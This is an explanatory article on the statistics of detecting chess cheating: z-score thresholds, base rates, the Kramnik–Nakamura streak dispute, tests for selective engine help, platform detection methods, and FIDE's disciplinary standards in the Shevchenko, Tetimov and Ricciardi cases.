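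Regan reaches a similar conclusion by estimating how often a coincidence would occur. In one case, a player wore a heavy sweater in hot June weather and had a z-score of 3.29, which honest players reach about once in 2,000 performances. Regan guessed that at most ten players a year dress like that. At that rate, an honest player would show both the odd clothing and the high score about once in 200 years.

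The calculation works only if officials would have considered the clothing suspicious before they saw the score. Regan's counterexample is a player in green sneakers, which are also rare but have nothing to do with cheating. Someone who keeps a list of ten such oddities will find a false match every 20 years instead of every 200. In the sweater case, a later version of the model and more games raised the score above 6.

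Two moderate z-scores can also combine into a strong one. Online platforms record clicks, move times and window switches, and they can express unusual behaviour as a z-score alongside the one for move quality. If the two scores are independent and equally important, an analyst adds them and divides by the square root of 2, so two scores of 3.5 give 4.95. If the same trait affects both, for example because a strong player moves both fast and well, the combined score is too high.

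### Many players, many chances

The number of players tested, N, cancels out of the rule for the odds. Testing ten times as many people yields ten times as many guilty players and ten times as many false alarms. The odds that a flagged player is guilty stay the same, but more innocent people are accused.

Regan counts nearly 100,000 player performances a year at FIDE events that award prizes. If every player were honest, about 135 of those performances would still reach a z-score of 3, three would reach 4, and one would reach 4.25. A score of 5 would occur about once in 35 years. Using the online threshold of 4.25 for in-person events would therefore produce about one false presumption of cheating a year, and only about nine correct ones even if the test caught every cheater.

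Regan proposed the threshold of 5.00 for this reason in *Littlewood’s Law* (2013). He counted about 1,000 performances a week in *The Week in Chess*, an online round-up of tournaments, and compared high scores to floods. A 4.00 is a seven-month flood, a 4.75 a twenty-year flood and a 5.00 a sixty-year flood. (His later, larger count of performances accounts for the shorter interval of 35 years.)

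On a large platform, even a threshold of 4.25 would produce many false alarms. Chess.com analysed about 20 million games a day in early 2025, according to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. If it grouped each day's games into two million sets of ten and flagged every set with a score above 4.25, it would flag about 21 sets from honest players a day. Each flagged player might still be very likely to have cheated, because flagged cheats would far outnumber flagged honest players.

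The danger is greater when someone notices a remarkable result first and tests it afterwards. In a tournament of 100 honest players, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have a 1-in-100 performance, and spectators are likely to talk about that player. In *Littlewood's Law*, Regan says that officials who test a tournament's surprise performer and find a z-score of 2.50 should do "absolutely nothing". Even a score slightly above 3 should count for nothing unless something other than the player's results or moves, such as physical evidence, singled the player out.

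In these cases, the false positive rate in the formula must be the chance that the whole search would turn up a result this striking. Twelve coin tosses have a 1 in 4,096 chance of all landing heads. But when Rosenthal (2025) repeatedly simulated series of 10,000 tosses in *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, 69.8% of the trials contained a run of at least twelve heads.

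### Nakamura's winning streaks

Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, was studying a dispute between Kramnik, the target of the 2006 accusations, and the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. In November 2023, Kramnik questioned a streak of 46 three-minute games on Chess.com in which Nakamura had won 45 and drawn one. Kramnik calculated that Nakamura, rated about 3300 on the site, had performed like a player rated 3627, and argued that the streak was too improbable to ignore. Nakamura replied that Kramnik had cherry-picked it from thousands of games.

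Chess.com's chief executive asked Rosenthal to investigate, without pay, and supplied the data. Rosenthal used 293,047 games by seven top players to estimate how the chances of a win and a draw depend on the players' ratings and on who has White. He found virtually no tendency for Nakamura to do better than expected just after doing so in the previous game, so he could multiply the probabilities of successive games.

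Under this model, the chance of scoring at least 45.5 points in those 46 games was 1 in 521. Nakamura's expected score was 40.4, because his opponents were much weaker. He had an even rarer streak in March 2020, when he scored 40.5 out of 41 against opponents with an average rating of 3008. The chance of that was 1 in 6,943.

But Nakamura had played 57,421 games on the site in just over ten years. Rosenthal simulated the whole record 10,000 times with the actual opponents, and in 45% of the simulations the rarest streak was at least as improbable as the one from 2020. He also compared Nakamura's second-rarest streak with the second-rarest in each simulation, and so on down to the 21st. The most unusual result was for the fourth-rarest streak, where 12.3% of the simulations had one at least as improbable. One result this unusual is not surprising among 21 comparisons.

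Kramnik objected that Rosenthal had mixed different time limits and let Nakamura's own games influence the model. Rosenthal repeated the analysis with only three-minute games, which raised the figure for the rarest streak to 46.2%, and then with Nakamura's games excluded from the estimates, which raised it to 54.8%. Kramnik also asked why Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, had so few comparable streaks. Carlsen had played only 5,104 games on the site, and his average rating advantage was 242 points, compared with Nakamura's 400.

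In *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024) applied the rule for the odds directly. Their base rate came from the former world champion Viswanathan Anand, who had guessed that 1 in 10,000 players cheat online. They put the probability of the streak at 0.0286 if Nakamura was honest and at 1 if he cheated. This gives a 99.65% probability of innocence, or 93.5% with a base rate of 1 in 500.

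These percentages are less reliable than they look. Maharaj and colleagues treated Nakamura's expected score per game, 0.89, as his chance of winning, although part of an expected score comes from draws. They also calculated the chance of exactly 45 wins in 46 games, which allows the remaining game to be a loss. These two choices largely explain why their probability is about 15 times Rosenthal's. With Rosenthal's 1 in 521, their formula gives 95% for the lower base rate and only 49% for the higher one.

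That last figure is no reason to suspect Nakamura. It comes from treating the 46 games as if they had been chosen in advance, and from assuming that every cheat would produce such a streak. Maharaj and colleagues reject the charge of cherry-picking by citing the likelihood principle, which holds that the reasons for stopping an experiment do not affect the evidence in its data. But the principle does not justify discarding tens of thousands of other games. An honest player with a record like Nakamura's would have a streak at least as rare as his rarest 45% of the time, so finding one can multiply the odds of cheating by at most 1 / 0.45, or 2.2. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability of cheating is then at most about 1 in 4,500.

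The grandmaster David Smerdon later used Kramnik's parameters to test streaks by the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com. According to FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025*, a disciplinary decision on Kramnik's public statements, Smerdon found the streaks consistent with normal variation. Regan and the statistician Jeff Sonas endorsed Rosenthal's method, and Regan found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's games in Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly blitz event for titled players.

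Kramnik called Smerdon's and Rosenthal's work flawed or fabricated, and said he studies "overperforming streaks", not winning streaks. Rosenthal's probabilities already account for the opponents' ratings, so they do measure overperformance. Kramnik has not fully disclosed his method, so FIDE's panel declined to rule that it was unreliable.

Ordinary streaks don't prove that a player is honest either. As Rosenthal points out, someone who cheats in every game would gain a very high rating, which would make their streaks look normal. Someone who cheats in every other game would keep losing the honest games and might have no long streaks.

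### Estimating a hidden base rate

The base rates behind all these odds are rough. Anand's guess for online chess is 200 times lower than Regan's estimate. Regan bases his in-person figure on experience and on the scores he sees, so it leaves out cheaters whose scores look normal.

Analysts can estimate a cheating rate without identifying anyone by counting how many more players score unusually well than chance would produce. Chess.com's fair-play team did this in *Estimating Cheating Rates in Titled Tuesday* (2024). The team simulated every Titled Tuesday event thousands of times to find a range that should contain at least 95% of each player's scores, then counted the players who finished above their range. In one July 2023 event, eight of 438 players did so, while the simulations predicted five. The three extra players give an estimated cheating rate of 0.68%.

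Chance alone produced eight or more such players in 17% of the simulations, so a single event is weak evidence. The estimate was above zero in slightly under two thirds of all events from November 2020 to March 2024, and below 2% in 99% of them. That agrees reasonably well with the team's account closures for cheating in Titled Tuesday, which affected 1.1% of participants over one year.

But cheaters who stay within their expected range do not add to the surplus. If only one in four cheaters finishes above that range, the estimate of 0.68% should be about 2.7%. The team looked for occasional cheaters by combining 10 or 20 consecutive events, which raised the estimates, though most stayed below 2%. A player who cheats regularly also gains rating points, which raises their expected score and hides part of the effect.

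Regan used a different method to check Titled Tuesday in *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions*. He averaged the screening scores of the lower-rated player in each game, using official FIDE ratings because online cheating could not have inflated them. Honest players should average 50, and none of his averages exceeded that. If 2% of these players had scored 15 points above their honest level, the average would have risen by 0.3, several times its margin of error. Rare or subtle cheating would not show up, and a small error in his adjustments for faster games or outdated ratings could hide more cheating. The averages are good evidence against mass cheating, but they cannot distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

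Surveys can count cheats whom no test has caught, provided that people answer honestly. Researchers encourage honesty with the randomised response technique, which uses chance to conceal who has cheated. For example, each person is asked whether they have cheated and rolls a die in private. They say "yes" if they roll a six and answer truthfully otherwise. About one sixth of the group will say yes because of the die. If 20% say yes, the estimated cheating rate is (0.20 − 1/6) / (5/6), or 4%, and nobody can tell which of the people who said yes have cheated.

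Schu and Haller (2025), in *Cheating and doping in chess*, used this technique with 1,924 German club players. They estimated that 7.1% had cheated over the board in the past 12 months and 6.2% online, as quoted in *Study*, a Lichess forum discussion. These figures include cheating without an engine, such as prearranging results. Most of the over-the-board cases involved advice from another person and fewer than 10% involved electronic devices, according to *How much cheating* (2025), a chess blogger's post about the survey.

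That would mean up to 0.7% of the players used a device at least once during the year. If each did so in one tournament out of ten, about 1 performance in 1,400 would be assisted, more than three times Regan's higher estimate. The comparison is loose because the survey covered ordinary club players and Regan mostly studies rated tournaments.

Some respondents answer dishonestly even when a survey uses a die. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* reports a survey of recreational triathletes in Frankfurt that also estimated how many people ignored the instructions and answered "no". About 65% did this and 12% admitted to physical doping, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 12% to 77%.

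If the base rate of cheating is ten times lower than Regan believes, FIDE could compensate by raising the in-person threshold from 5.0 to about 5.4. But more cheaters would then escape. If their scores average 5, with a standard deviation of 1, the test would catch a third of them instead of half.

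## Detecting help used on only a few moves

Cheaters who consult an engine only now and then are the most likely to stay below any threshold. Occasional help can still change the result, because a game can depend on one or two decisions. The tests described so far add up matches or losses over all of a player's moves, so a few engine moves among dozens of ordinary ones have little effect on the total.

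### What a few engine moves are worth

Keren measured the benefit in games between engines. Both sides used Stockfish at a strength of 1500, and a third copy, at its top setting of 3190, could replace a limited number of White's moves. The helper picked these moves either at random or by estimating how much each replacement would improve White's result. White's average score per game was as follows:

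| Most moves the helper could replace | Random moves | Selected moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 |

Each figure averages a million games, which keeps the standard error below 0.001. The last two figures for selected moves come from a simpler selection method, which gave scores of only 0.656 with one move and 0.762 with two. By the Elo formula, a player would expect to score 0.705 against someone rated about 150 points lower and 0.822 against someone rated about 265 points lower.

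People would probably gain less, because they more often lose the advantage a good position gives them. Keren compared the engines with Lichess players rated 1500 to 1520 and found that, from equally good positions, the humans scored about 0.08 less on average. Subtracting this lowers the one-move figure to 0.63, which is still well above 0.51. The correction is crude because the gap widens as the advantage grows. From positions worth 0.75 at move 30, the engines scored 0.81 and the humans 0.64.

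Even the lower estimate gives a cheat about one extra point over a nine-round tournament. Suppose a player rated 1600 gets one engine move per game and would have missed all nine without help. Over 270 moves, an analyst would expect about 116 matches with the engine, with a standard deviation of 8. Nine extra matches raise the z-score by only 1.1, and about one honest player in seven scores at least that high. Reaching a z-score of 5 would take about 20 such tournaments, and by then the player's rating would have risen and hidden part of the effect. A test of average loss may do somewhat better, because it also reflects how serious the avoided mistakes would have been.

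### Where the good moves fall

A match count also ignores which positions the matches came from. If a player has a 75% chance of finding the engine's move in each of a game's 20 easy positions and a 30% chance in each of its ten hard ones, the expected total is 18 matches. A player who matches 15 times in the easy positions and three times in the hard ones has a z-score of 0. So does a player who matches nine times in each group, even though that is three times the expected number in the hard positions and six fewer than expected in the easy ones.

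Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, propose a test for help used on only a few moves. They treat a game as an ordered path and record, at each move, the move number, the difficulty of the position, the quality of the move played and the number of engine matches so far. They measure difficulty by how much the engine's values for the leading moves differ.

If difficulty runs along one axis of a graph and quality along the other, the game becomes a line from point to point. An honest player who simply plays worse in harder positions moves back and forth along one slope, and the line encloses almost no area. If good moves tend to follow a rise in difficulty, the line keeps circling in the same direction. The area it sweeps out, counted as positive in one direction and negative in the other, is called the Lévy area. With c_t for the difficulty at move t and q_t for the quality,

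area = ½ × the sum over all moves of (c_(t−1) × q_t − c_t × q_(t−1))

Suppose the difficulty over four moves is 0, 1, 0, 0. If the quality of a player's moves is 0, −1, 0, 0, the area is 0. If the quality is 0, 0, 1, 0, the area is ½, because the good move came just after the hard position. The full test calculates six such areas, one for each pair of recorded quantities, and measures how far they are from those of typical honest games.

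The example also shows a weakness, because a player who finds a brilliant move in the hard position itself, so that quality runs 0, 1, 0, 0, gets an area of 0 too. The area that pairs difficulty with the match count responds to such a move, but in Turk and Polson's main simulation nearly all the signal came from difficulty and quality. Honest players can also produce the delay the test is designed to detect, since someone who works out a combination in a hard position will often play the next few moves accurately, having already calculated them.

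A simpler statistic, such as the correlation between difficulty and quality, would distinguish the two players with 18 matches. Turk and Polson correctly prove that match rates and average losses cannot detect a reshuffling of good and bad moves, but they don't show that detecting one requires a method as elaborate as theirs.

### A score that officials can check after every game

One game is too short for reliably detecting help on only a few moves, so investigators have to combine evidence from many games. But testing each game separately makes it more likely that an honest player will be flagged at least once. If the test has a 1% false positive rate, the chance is 45% over 60 games.

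Turk and Polson avoid this with an e-process, a running score that behaves like the money of a gambler betting against the player's honesty. The score starts at 1. After each game, the method calculates the share of honest games that look at least as unusual and converts it into a multiplier for the score. If only 1% of honest games are as unusual, the score is multiplied by 4.45. If half of them are, it is multiplied by 0.64. The multipliers average at most 1 over honest games, so an honest player's score is not expected to grow.

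Officials choose the false positive rate they can accept, α, and flag a player whose score reaches 1/α, which is 100 for a rate of 1%. Ville's inequality guarantees that an honest player has at most a 1% chance of *ever* reaching 100, however often anyone checks the score. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at 100 and profit on average, which the multipliers rule out.

In one simulated match with heavy assistance, the score passed 100 after the tenth game. Two very unusual games each multiplied it by almost 18, and five of the other eight reduced it.

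The guarantee applies to one player at a time. Turk and Polson write that officials can monitor any number of players without a correction, but among 100,000 honest players, a threshold of 100 could produce up to 1,000 false alarms. With an in-person cheating rate of 1 in 10,000, a flagged player would almost certainly be innocent, even if the test caught every cheat.

A stricter threshold takes more games to reach. In the simulations, heavy assistance raised the natural logarithm of the score by 0.313 per game on average, so reaching a score of 100 should take about ln(100) / 0.313, or 15 games. Matching the false positive rate of FIDE's in-person threshold, 1 in 3.5 million, would require a score of 3.5 million, which would take about 48 games.

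The guarantee also fails if the reference games don't represent the player's honest play. Turk and Polson warn that improvement, new openings or a different time limit can make honest games look unusual. The multipliers may then average more than 1, and the score can keep growing without any cheating.

### How much help the method catches

Turk and Polson tested their method on simulated players. They used a formula to generate the difficulty and quality of 40 moves per game, rather than simulating actual chess moves. For honest players, quality fell as difficulty rose, with random variation added. For assisted players, the formula mixed in a component of quality that rose with the difficulty of the *previous* position.

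None of 400 honest players reached the threshold of 100 in 60 games. The method caught 98% of the most heavily assisted players, half of them within 14 games. It caught 46% of those with moderate help, and 2.5% and 0.8% of those at the two mildest levels.

A second simulation varied the number of assisted moves. Over 40 games, the detection power was:

| Assisted moves per 40-move game | Players caught |
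|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | almost none |
| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 20 | 100% |

Help on fewer than about a fifth to a third of the moves is therefore hard to detect, even with a method designed to find selective assistance. In Keren's experiment, help on one or two moves per game, far below that range, was enough to produce large gains.

The test could perform worse on real games, because these figures measure how well it finds a pattern that Turk and Polson built into the data. They also simulated honest players with the published accuracy of Carlsen and Nakamura, and the test flagged 0.3% of the simulated Carlsens and none of the simulated Nakamuras. These results are not evidence about either man's actual games, because the simulation gave honest players no link between difficulty and later quality for the test to find.

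Turk and Polson recommend combining their test with the usual averages. They compared the options on two kinds of cheat. The figures below give the probability that a test rates a randomly chosen assisted game as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Simulated cheat | Averages only | Path only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little help on every move | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
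| Honest averages, best moves in the hardest positions | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The second cheat is rather artificial because the simulation rearranged an honest player's moves, so the cheat gave away as much value per game as the honest player. Someone who cheats to win will usually give away less, and some of that reduction can show up in an average.

### An experiment with known cheaters

Detection power is hard to measure on real people because nobody knows for certain who cheated. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and an economist at the University of Queensland, solved this by assigning the cheaters himself. *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*, by his student von Hippel, describes the design. Eight players, rated roughly 1700 to 2300, played 56 games anonymously online. Before a game, the organisers told some players they would be cheaters in that round. They then sent those players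 Stockfish's suggestions at moments the organisers considered critical, which the players were free to ignore.

After the tournament, players could file complaints against their opponents. They gained a point for a correct complaint and lost a point for a false one. A cheater who was accused lost 1.5 points. The organisers paid players according to their final totals, so players had a reason to hide their own cheating and to accuse others only when fairly confident.

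The accusations were correct 69% of the time, according to *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*, Pedro Pinhata's Chess.com report on an interview with Smerdon. Smerdon compared this with 50% for chance, which implies that about half the opponents were cheating. An accusation therefore multiplied the odds of cheating by about 2.2. With Regan's base rate of 1 in 50 for online cheating, accusations of the same quality would be correct only about 1 time in 23.

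The strongest predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made, whether or not the opponent was cheating. The number of engine moves the opponent had played made no difference. Smerdon suspects that players shift the blame for their own mistakes, but suspicion could also cause the mistakes, since people who thought they were facing a cheater felt powerless and played worse.

Cheaters also played worse on the moves they chose themselves, which Smerdon attributes to distraction and guilt. Neither affects Keren's engines, which is another reason to expect people to gain less than the engines did from the same number of assisted moves. The experiment had only eight players, too few to establish how much less, and Smerdon acknowledges that cheaters may improve with practice.

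The team then used the games in an online survey of more than 10,000 people. Each participant saw seven games, with the players' approximate ratings, the engine's evaluation over time and the time spent on each move, and had to decide whether someone had cheated. The average success rate was about 54%, and people with more than ten years' experience reached only 58%. Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players, got three out of seven. Forty-five participants got all seven right, but random guessing would produce about 78 perfect scores among 10,000 people, so these scores are not evidence of special talent.

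Smerdon considers the survey harder than real detection because participants never saw several games by the same person. His results are still a good reason to distrust accusations based on a single game.

### Signals beyond the moves

Chess.com listed some of its detection methods in the *Hans Niemann Report* (2022), which it published after the American grandmaster Hans Niemann beat Carlsen and faced accusations of cheating. Besides comparing moves with an engine's, its analysts consider:

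- the time spent on each move, relative to the difficulty of the position
- "browser behavior", such as switching to another window
- the player's past results and those of comparable players

Someone who relies on an engine may spend as long on an obvious recapture as on a difficult sacrifice. Regan would like to use move times, but his model leaves them out because many game records lack them.

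Browser records are especially useful for detecting selective assistance because they can identify which moves to examine. In the example of the player with nine engine moves, the z-score over the whole tournament was about 1. Now suppose the records show that the player left the game window before exactly those nine moves. At the player's usual match rate of 43%, the chance of matching the engine on all nine is about 1 in 2,000, and it would be smaller still in difficult positions. As with the heavy sweater, the analyst must choose the moves before checking which ones matched. People also switch windows for innocent reasons, so switching proves little unless their moves improve afterwards.

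Dot Esports reports that Chess.com made this comparison for Niemann and found that he played significantly better after clicking away from the game. Chess.com concluded that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, but found no direct evidence that he had cheated against Carlsen or in any other in-person game. Niemann had admitted to cheating online at 12 and 16, but said he had never cheated while streaming and had not cheated in an event with prize money since he was 12.

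Account history can also help. In August 2025 Chess.com focused on players who cheat soon after opening an account, which led to what its *Fair Play Update* calls a small but meaningful increase in closures. Lichess, the free platform, uses a program called Irwin to look for play typical of engines and another called Kaladin to look for play that is unusual for the player, according to a post in its forum thread *How Do Lichess Detect Cheater?*.

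Chess.com closes most accounts automatically, but refers titled players to a panel of eight analysts. The panel closes an account only if the analysts assigned to the case unanimously find the evidence conclusive (Korley, 2025, *Titled Review Process Explained*). The *Hans Niemann Report*, quoted by Kotaku, describes a player rated nearly 2700 whose results over ten games were not necessarily enough to act on. Chess.com's experts decided that the player had used an engine selectively, and the player confessed. This case shows that expert review can catch selective assistance, but not how often it succeeds or makes mistakes. Smerdon's survey suggests that strong players cannot reliably detect selective assistance from a single game, though Chess.com's analysts have far more data.

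Since September 2025, players in most of Chess.com's prize events have had to use Proctor, a program that lets staff watch them through two cameras, listen to them, and see their screens and running applications. Korley (2025) reports in *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events* that account closures from prize events fell by half. After Proctor became mandatory, staff caught six players breaking the rules on it, mostly through impersonation or help from another person, and used the video to settle every case. The only engine user they caught on Proctor was playing before it became mandatory. The drop in closures is consistent with Proctor deterring cheats, but closures would also fall if the remaining cheats had become harder to detect.

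### What secrecy costs

Chess.com's system uses more than 100 gameplay factors, but the company doesn't say what they are or how it combines them. It argues in *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* that publishing its methods would help cheaters avoid them. That concern is reasonable, especially for browser signals, because a cheater who knew about them could stop producing them.

Because Chess.com keeps details of its detection system secret, outsiders cannot check how often it is wrong. They don't know how many honest players it would flag, or whether it counts two closely related signals as independent evidence. Chess.com says that Natesh Pillai, a Harvard statistician, confirmed in 2016 that its algorithms worked as intended, and that the US Chess Federation endorsed the system in 2020 after a review by statistical experts. Neither review covers the changes made since. The company has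 also shown its methods to dozens of strong players, but those whose praise it publishes had to sign non-disclosure agreements, so they cannot explain what convinced them.

Lichess has published the code of both its programs, but that alone doesn't make them easy to check. In the forum discussion *Anti-cheating*, scchess (2021) complained that Irwin's code had no documentation of its inputs, its data format or what exactly it predicts.

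A platform could let outsiders measure its error rates while keeping its signals secret. Independent researchers could arrange games in which only they know who is receiving help, as Smerdon did, and have the platform judge those games alongside ordinary ones. The researchers could then publish the false positive rate and the detection power for different amounts of help.

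## Deciding a case: evidence and standard of proof

FIDE separates the people who investigate suspected cheating from those who judge it. The case of Kirill Shevchenko, then a grandmaster among the world's top 100, went through nearly every stage of the process.

### From complaint to ruling

On the second day of the Spanish Team Championship in October 2024, arbiters learned that someone had left a phone in a toilet with a handwritten note asking people not to touch it. According to FIDE's *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship*, the first ruling in the case, the chief arbiter had the toilet locked to see who would come back. Shevchenko tried the locked door but did not use another toilet that was open. Both of his opponents so far had complained about how often he left the board. McGourty (2024) reported in *Shevchenko Expelled From Spanish Team Championship After Phone Found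 In Toilet* that the arbiters also connected him with the phone through the handwriting. They expelled him from the tournament.

Anyone with a FIDE identity number can file a complaint, which must be in writing and state all its grounds. During a tournament, the complaint goes to the chief fair play officer or, if there is none, to the chief arbiter. Someone who complains afterwards must explain the delay. FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the unsupported assumption that a player is doing too well for their rating. Its Fair Play Commission can also open a case itself or act on an arbiter's report. It leaves most cases from smaller events to national federations, whose bans apply only in their own country unless FIDE adopts them.

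The commission can appoint one investigator or a panel of up to three members. They consider physical evidence, witnesses' observations and statistics, and can request more evidence. In 2024 FIDE added grandmasters' opinions as an explicit example of such evidence (*Table of Changes*, 2024). Given the results of Smerdon's survey, these opinions deserve little weight when they concern a single game.

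Everyone involved must keep the case confidential until the investigation ends, and FIDE can discipline anyone who doesn't. If the panel unanimously finds too little evidence, it dismisses the complaint. Otherwise, it proposes a penalty, but only after informing the accused player in writing and giving them a chance to submit statements and documents. The Fair Play Commission then decides by majority vote whether to refer the case for judgment.

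The judges belong to the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission, which FIDE (2026) describes as independent of its president and other elected bodies. Three of its members ruled on Shevchenko's case. A player who loses a case can appeal to a second chamber within 21 days for a fee of €500. The Fair Play Commission can also appeal, but only against an acquittal or a clearly inappropriate penalty. The final appeal is to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, an international tribunal in Switzerland.

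An investigator took four days to find a prima facie case against Shevchenko, meaning enough evidence to require an answer from him (FIDE, 2024). The ethics commission suspended him the next day. The first ruling came in March 2025 and the appeal ruling in August, more than ten months after the incident.

The Fair Play Regulations that FIDE has applied since 18 November 2024 appear to be still in force. In December 2025 the FIDE Council updated the Fair Play Commission's definitions, financial rules and title rules, but FIDE (2025) lists no change to the regulations themselves. No change appears in the Council's published decisions of August 2026 (FIDE, 2026) or in ChessBase's summary of the October 2026 General Assembly, *Main decisions of the FIDE General Assembly 2026* (2026).

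### How sure the judges must be

FIDE's ethics commission uses a standard of proof called "comfortable satisfaction", which it explained in *Motivation*, a 2018 document that gives the reasons for two earlier verdicts. This standard lies between the civil one, which usually requires that an account be more likely than not, and the criminal one, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. It moves closer to the criminal standard as the accusation and its consequences become more serious. The commission regards computer cheating as a kind of fraud, so it requires strong evidence.

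The difference between the criminal and civil standards of proof matters most when nobody saw the cheating and the judges have to infer it. To convict, a criminal court must find that guilt is the only reasonable explanation of the evidence, while a civil court can choose the most reasonable of several explanations. The ethics commission looks for "clear, convincing and satisfactory evidence", which may consist of many circumstances that each prove little.

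FIDE's standard of 99% to 99.9% confidence is less exact than it looks. Judges can apply it to a z-score when the base rate is known, but nobody can calculate the probability that an innocent player would try a locked toilet door and ignore an open one. Judges who combine such facts with a score have to estimate, and two careful judges could reach quite different probabilities.

FIDE bears the initial burden of proof. Once it has established a prima facie case, the player must respond or will normally be convicted. The commission also holds that the criminal-law presumption of innocence does not apply in sports disciplinary cases.

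### When the player must prove innocence

Once FIDE starts proceedings, a z-score above the official threshold (5.00 over the board, 4.25 online) is enough by itself to shift the burden of proof to the player. As recently as 2018, when the commission explained its verdicts, FIDE's anti-cheating experts did not consider the statistical system ready to decide a case alone.

A good argument for the presumption is that a tiny earpiece or an accomplice in the audience may leave no trace, so a rule that required finding a device would let the most careful cheats go. The player is also best placed to explain an extraordinary result. Mark Watkins, a mathematician whom the commission called as an independent expert, compared the z-score to the biological passport used against doping, which tracks an athlete's blood values over time. The athlete has to explain an abnormal value, even though it does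 not in itself prove doping.

According to Watkins, an accused player could defend themselves by showing that the assumed rating was too low, that the moves came from preparation at home, or that another sound analysis gives a different result. He thought a rival analysis would be more convincing than an attack on Regan's method.

These defences help a player whose score is wrong, but not an honest player who got a correct high score by luck. A rival analysis would confirm that player's score, and no document can prove that the player just had an exceptionally good week. With Regan's base rate, such players could make up anywhere from one in 350 to one in 36 of those above the in-person threshold, depending on how many cheats the test catches.

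The burden is heavier in practice because a rival analysis takes time and expertise, while FIDE handles these cases under a fast-track procedure and each side pays its own costs. The presumption is easier to justify where officials have searched players and filmed the event, because an innocent player can then cite evidence other than the moves.

### Cases settled by confessions

FIDE did not convict a player on the presumption alone in any of the best-known cases. The case against Sébastien Feller rested on his accomplice's confession. According to FIDE, an intermediary in the playing hall signalled the engine's moves to Feller. The ethics commission banned him in 2012 for two years and nine months. Regan's scores for the affected moves were useful support, but the commission did not take statistics into account in any case until 2017.

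Igors Rausis confessed after his phone was found in a toilet. He admitted cheating on four occasions, three times with a phone and once by arranging a result in advance. FIDE found him guilty based on his own account, banned him for six years and revoked his grandmaster title. The phone alone would have proved much less, because it was connected with only one game.

### Cases settled by statistics and conduct

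The Bulgarian player Borislav Ivanov became famous in 2012 and 2013 for beating grandmasters with moves that closely matched an engine's. Regan found his results extremely unlikely for an honest player of his rating. Nobody found a device on him, but he refused to take off his shoes for a search at a tournament in 2013, and the organisers disqualified him. The refusal added evidence beyond the moves, since an honest player has much more reason to take off his shoes than to give up a tournament.

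The ethics commission first relied on statistics in 2017, when it convicted two amateurs, Ivan Tetimov and Arcangelo Ricciardi, and banned each for two years. Tetimov, rated 2158, had scored eight points out of nine at a tournament in Benidorm. During the ninth game he kept his left thumb over his left ear for two hours. Afterwards he let the arbiters inspect his right ear but not his left.

The commission called this behaviour suspicious but thought it might have had to acquit him without Regan's report. Regan had assumed a rating of 2260, about 100 points above the official one, to allow for improvement and uncertainty. The combined z-scores on 285 to 292 moves were:

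| Engine used for the test | Tetimov's combined z-score |
|---|---|
| Rybka (the official test) | 4.52 |
| Houdini | 4.50 |
| Komodo | 4.69 |
| Stockfish | 3.00 |

None of these scores reaches today's in-person threshold. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the official score gives odds of only about 30 to 1 that Tetimov cheated, even if the test catches every cheater. If one in ten players who behave as he did is cheating, the odds rise to about 35,000 to 1. Under the same assumption, Stockfish's score, which the commission called slightly anomalous, gives odds of about 80 to 1, a little below FIDE's 99% standard. The verdict looks sound, but the choice of engine matters more than the commission's brief remark suggests.

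The commission warned against treating a z-score as the probability of innocence, but then reported Regan's view that the likelihood of fair play was below 1 in 300,000. That figure would be right only if Tetimov's behaviour alone had made the probability that he was cheating at least 50%.

Ricciardi's case had stronger physical evidence. He was rated 1829 and led a tournament in Imperia, Italy, with six points out of seven. His results caught the attention of the chief arbiter, who noticed that he wore a thick, buttoned-up shirt in the heat, never left his seat and blinked rapidly before moving. These details prove little on their own, because an arbiter who watches any surprise leader this closely will probably notice something odd.

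A metal detector sounded before the eighth round. The arbiters found a pendant under Ricciardi's shirt, with wires leading to a small box in his armpit. He called the pendant a lucky charm, refused to let anyone examine it and left the tournament.

Ricciardi's lawyers argued that nobody had shown the device could communicate with anyone. The commission replied that it did not need such proof if the circumstances as a whole were convincing. It thought the evidence was probably sufficient even without the statistics, which gave an official z-score of 4.37. That seems right, because Ricciardi could have settled the matter by opening the box.

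### When a phone is enough

Shevchenko admitted using a phone to open Lichess during his game against Francisco Vallejo Pons, but denied that he had cheated effectively. The statistical evidence on this point was inconclusive. The Fair Play Commission, which opposed him in the appeal, noted that three of the eight tests on that game reached 2.50, the minimum for supporting evidence, but accepted that it could not use those three results and ignore the other five.

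Testing the Vallejo game by itself was legitimate because the confession had singled it out, but one game provides little evidence. Shevchenko said he stopped leaving the board around move 30, and the test ignores at least the first eight moves, so it covered only about 20 moves on which he could have had help. The first chamber rightly wrote that the results "do not exonerate" him. It also gave 4.5 as the threshold for a conviction on statistics alone, which matches neither of FIDE's official figures. The mistake made no difference because the scores were far too low for such a conviction.

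The two chambers disagreed about the offence. The first found only an attempt to cheat, banned Shevchenko for three years with one year suspended, and let him keep his grandmaster title. In FIDE's appeal ruling, also titled *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship* (2025), the Fair Play Commission argued that its rules do not distinguish between cheating and trying to cheat, because otherwise players caught with a phone could claim that they had not used it. The appeal chamber agreed and revoked the title. It regarded his confession as sufficient proof that he had cheated, according to the full text in Chessdom's *Three-year worldwide ban for Kirill Shevchenko, Grandmaster title is revoked* (2025).

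The chamber gave no weight to a second phone that a cleaner had reportedly found the day before, because nobody had submitted evidence of it. A phone in a shared toilet shows that somebody may be cheating, but investigators still have to connect it to a player.

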